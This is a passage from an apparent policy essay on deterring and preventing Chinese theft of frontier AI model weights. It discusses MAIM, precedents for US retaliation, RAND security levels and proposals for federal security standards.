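All four concern protection. The United States has not publicly committed to treating the theft of weights as an attack or named a penalty for it. The administration may prefer to stay vague, but it cannot deter Beijing with a threat it has never communicated.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to strike first, based on its own judgment of a rival's progress. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that governments could observe one another's progress well enough or agree on which step would justify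 sabotage.

These objections are stronger after a theft. A stolen model needs only a few dozen chips to run, so China could keep copies in many places, and American planners could not be confident of finding them all. Attacking the largest data centres would slow China's AI research but leave its hacking units with the stolen model. China could also attack American data centres and power stations in response, perhaps using the model to do so. The failed retaliation in *AI 2027* illustrates the same problem.

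High stakes did not produce open retaliation in the past either. In 2012 General Keith Alexander, then head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, called the theft of American intellectual property by hacking "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". The United States first indicted Chinese officers two years later. The argument for a harsher response is most convincing if leaders believe both that a particular model will soon be decisive and that an attack would stop China from using it. Leaders would find the second much harder to believe than the first.

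### Where the precedents may mislead

None of the eleven main cases since 2014 led to an open American cyberattack on China. If the chance of such an attack had been 24% each time, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in eleven cases. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, but the same officials and trade talks influenced several of them. The record therefore makes an open cyberattack look unlikely after a theft of weights, but doesn't come close to ruling it out.

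The cases also leave out any theft or response that stayed secret. If American hackers deleted or corrupted a stolen copy, both governments would have reason to stay silent, since China could not complain without admitting the theft.

No earlier theft gave China a tool that could immediately strengthen its next attack, as a stolen frontier model could. This could make American leaders more willing to act, because delay would increase the danger. It could also make them more cautious, because their opponent would have just acquired a better hacking model. The precedents cannot show which effect would be greater.

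### Preventing the theft

Threats of punishment are a weak deterrent when detection, attribution and punishment are all uncertain. If Washington detects half of all thefts, identifies the culprit in half of those, and imposes a serious penalty in half of the remaining cases, a thief has a one-in-eight chance of being punished. The penalty would have to harm China by more than eight times the model's value to outweigh the expected gain from stealing it. These probabilities are invented, but little in the record suggests that the real ones are much higher. Better security reduces the chance that a theft succeeds, regardless of who the thief is or the state of the trade truce.

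Current security is not good enough to stop a capable state. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 most operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 even those states' top-priority operations. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The rating comes from two anonymous people familiar with the matter, but it fits the news report's description of the companies' own security reviews. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company had about the same level of protection shortly before its model was stolen.

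AI companies are trying to improve their security. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These hires should help, but they are not evidence that the weights are any safer yet.

Weights are easier to protect than most of an AI company's secrets, because a company can keep them on a small number of guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast them with research techniques, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Protecting those techniques at the two highest security levels could require isolated buildings, government-style background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies may be unable to do some of this without government help. The restrictions would also slow research, and a company that adopted them alone could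 fall behind its competitors.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government must take responsibility for these companies' security instead of leaving it to them as a business decision. Lohn proposes mandatory federal standards for the largest developers. A revenue threshold of $500 million, which California already uses in its AI safety law, would exempt companies that could not afford to comply. If Congress cannot pass such a law, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might be able to issue directives like those that already apply to pipelines and railways. However, CISA has lost many of its staff and would have to rebuild before it could enforce them.

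AI may also change how well defences work. Companies usually protect a network with several imperfect layers and expect an intruder to fail at one of them. Lohn warned that this approach fails against an AI system that keeps probing until it finds a gap in every layer, although in April he considered the danger mostly hypothetical. AI can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses, and it was not yet clear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

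A company would have a much better chance of stopping a theft before the weights were gone if it limited who could copy them, slowed outgoing transfers and checked its logs every day. These ordinary measures would also strengthen any later prosecution. Lohn wants Congress to make security assurances of this kind a condition of public support for AI developers, including help with energy, finance and construction.
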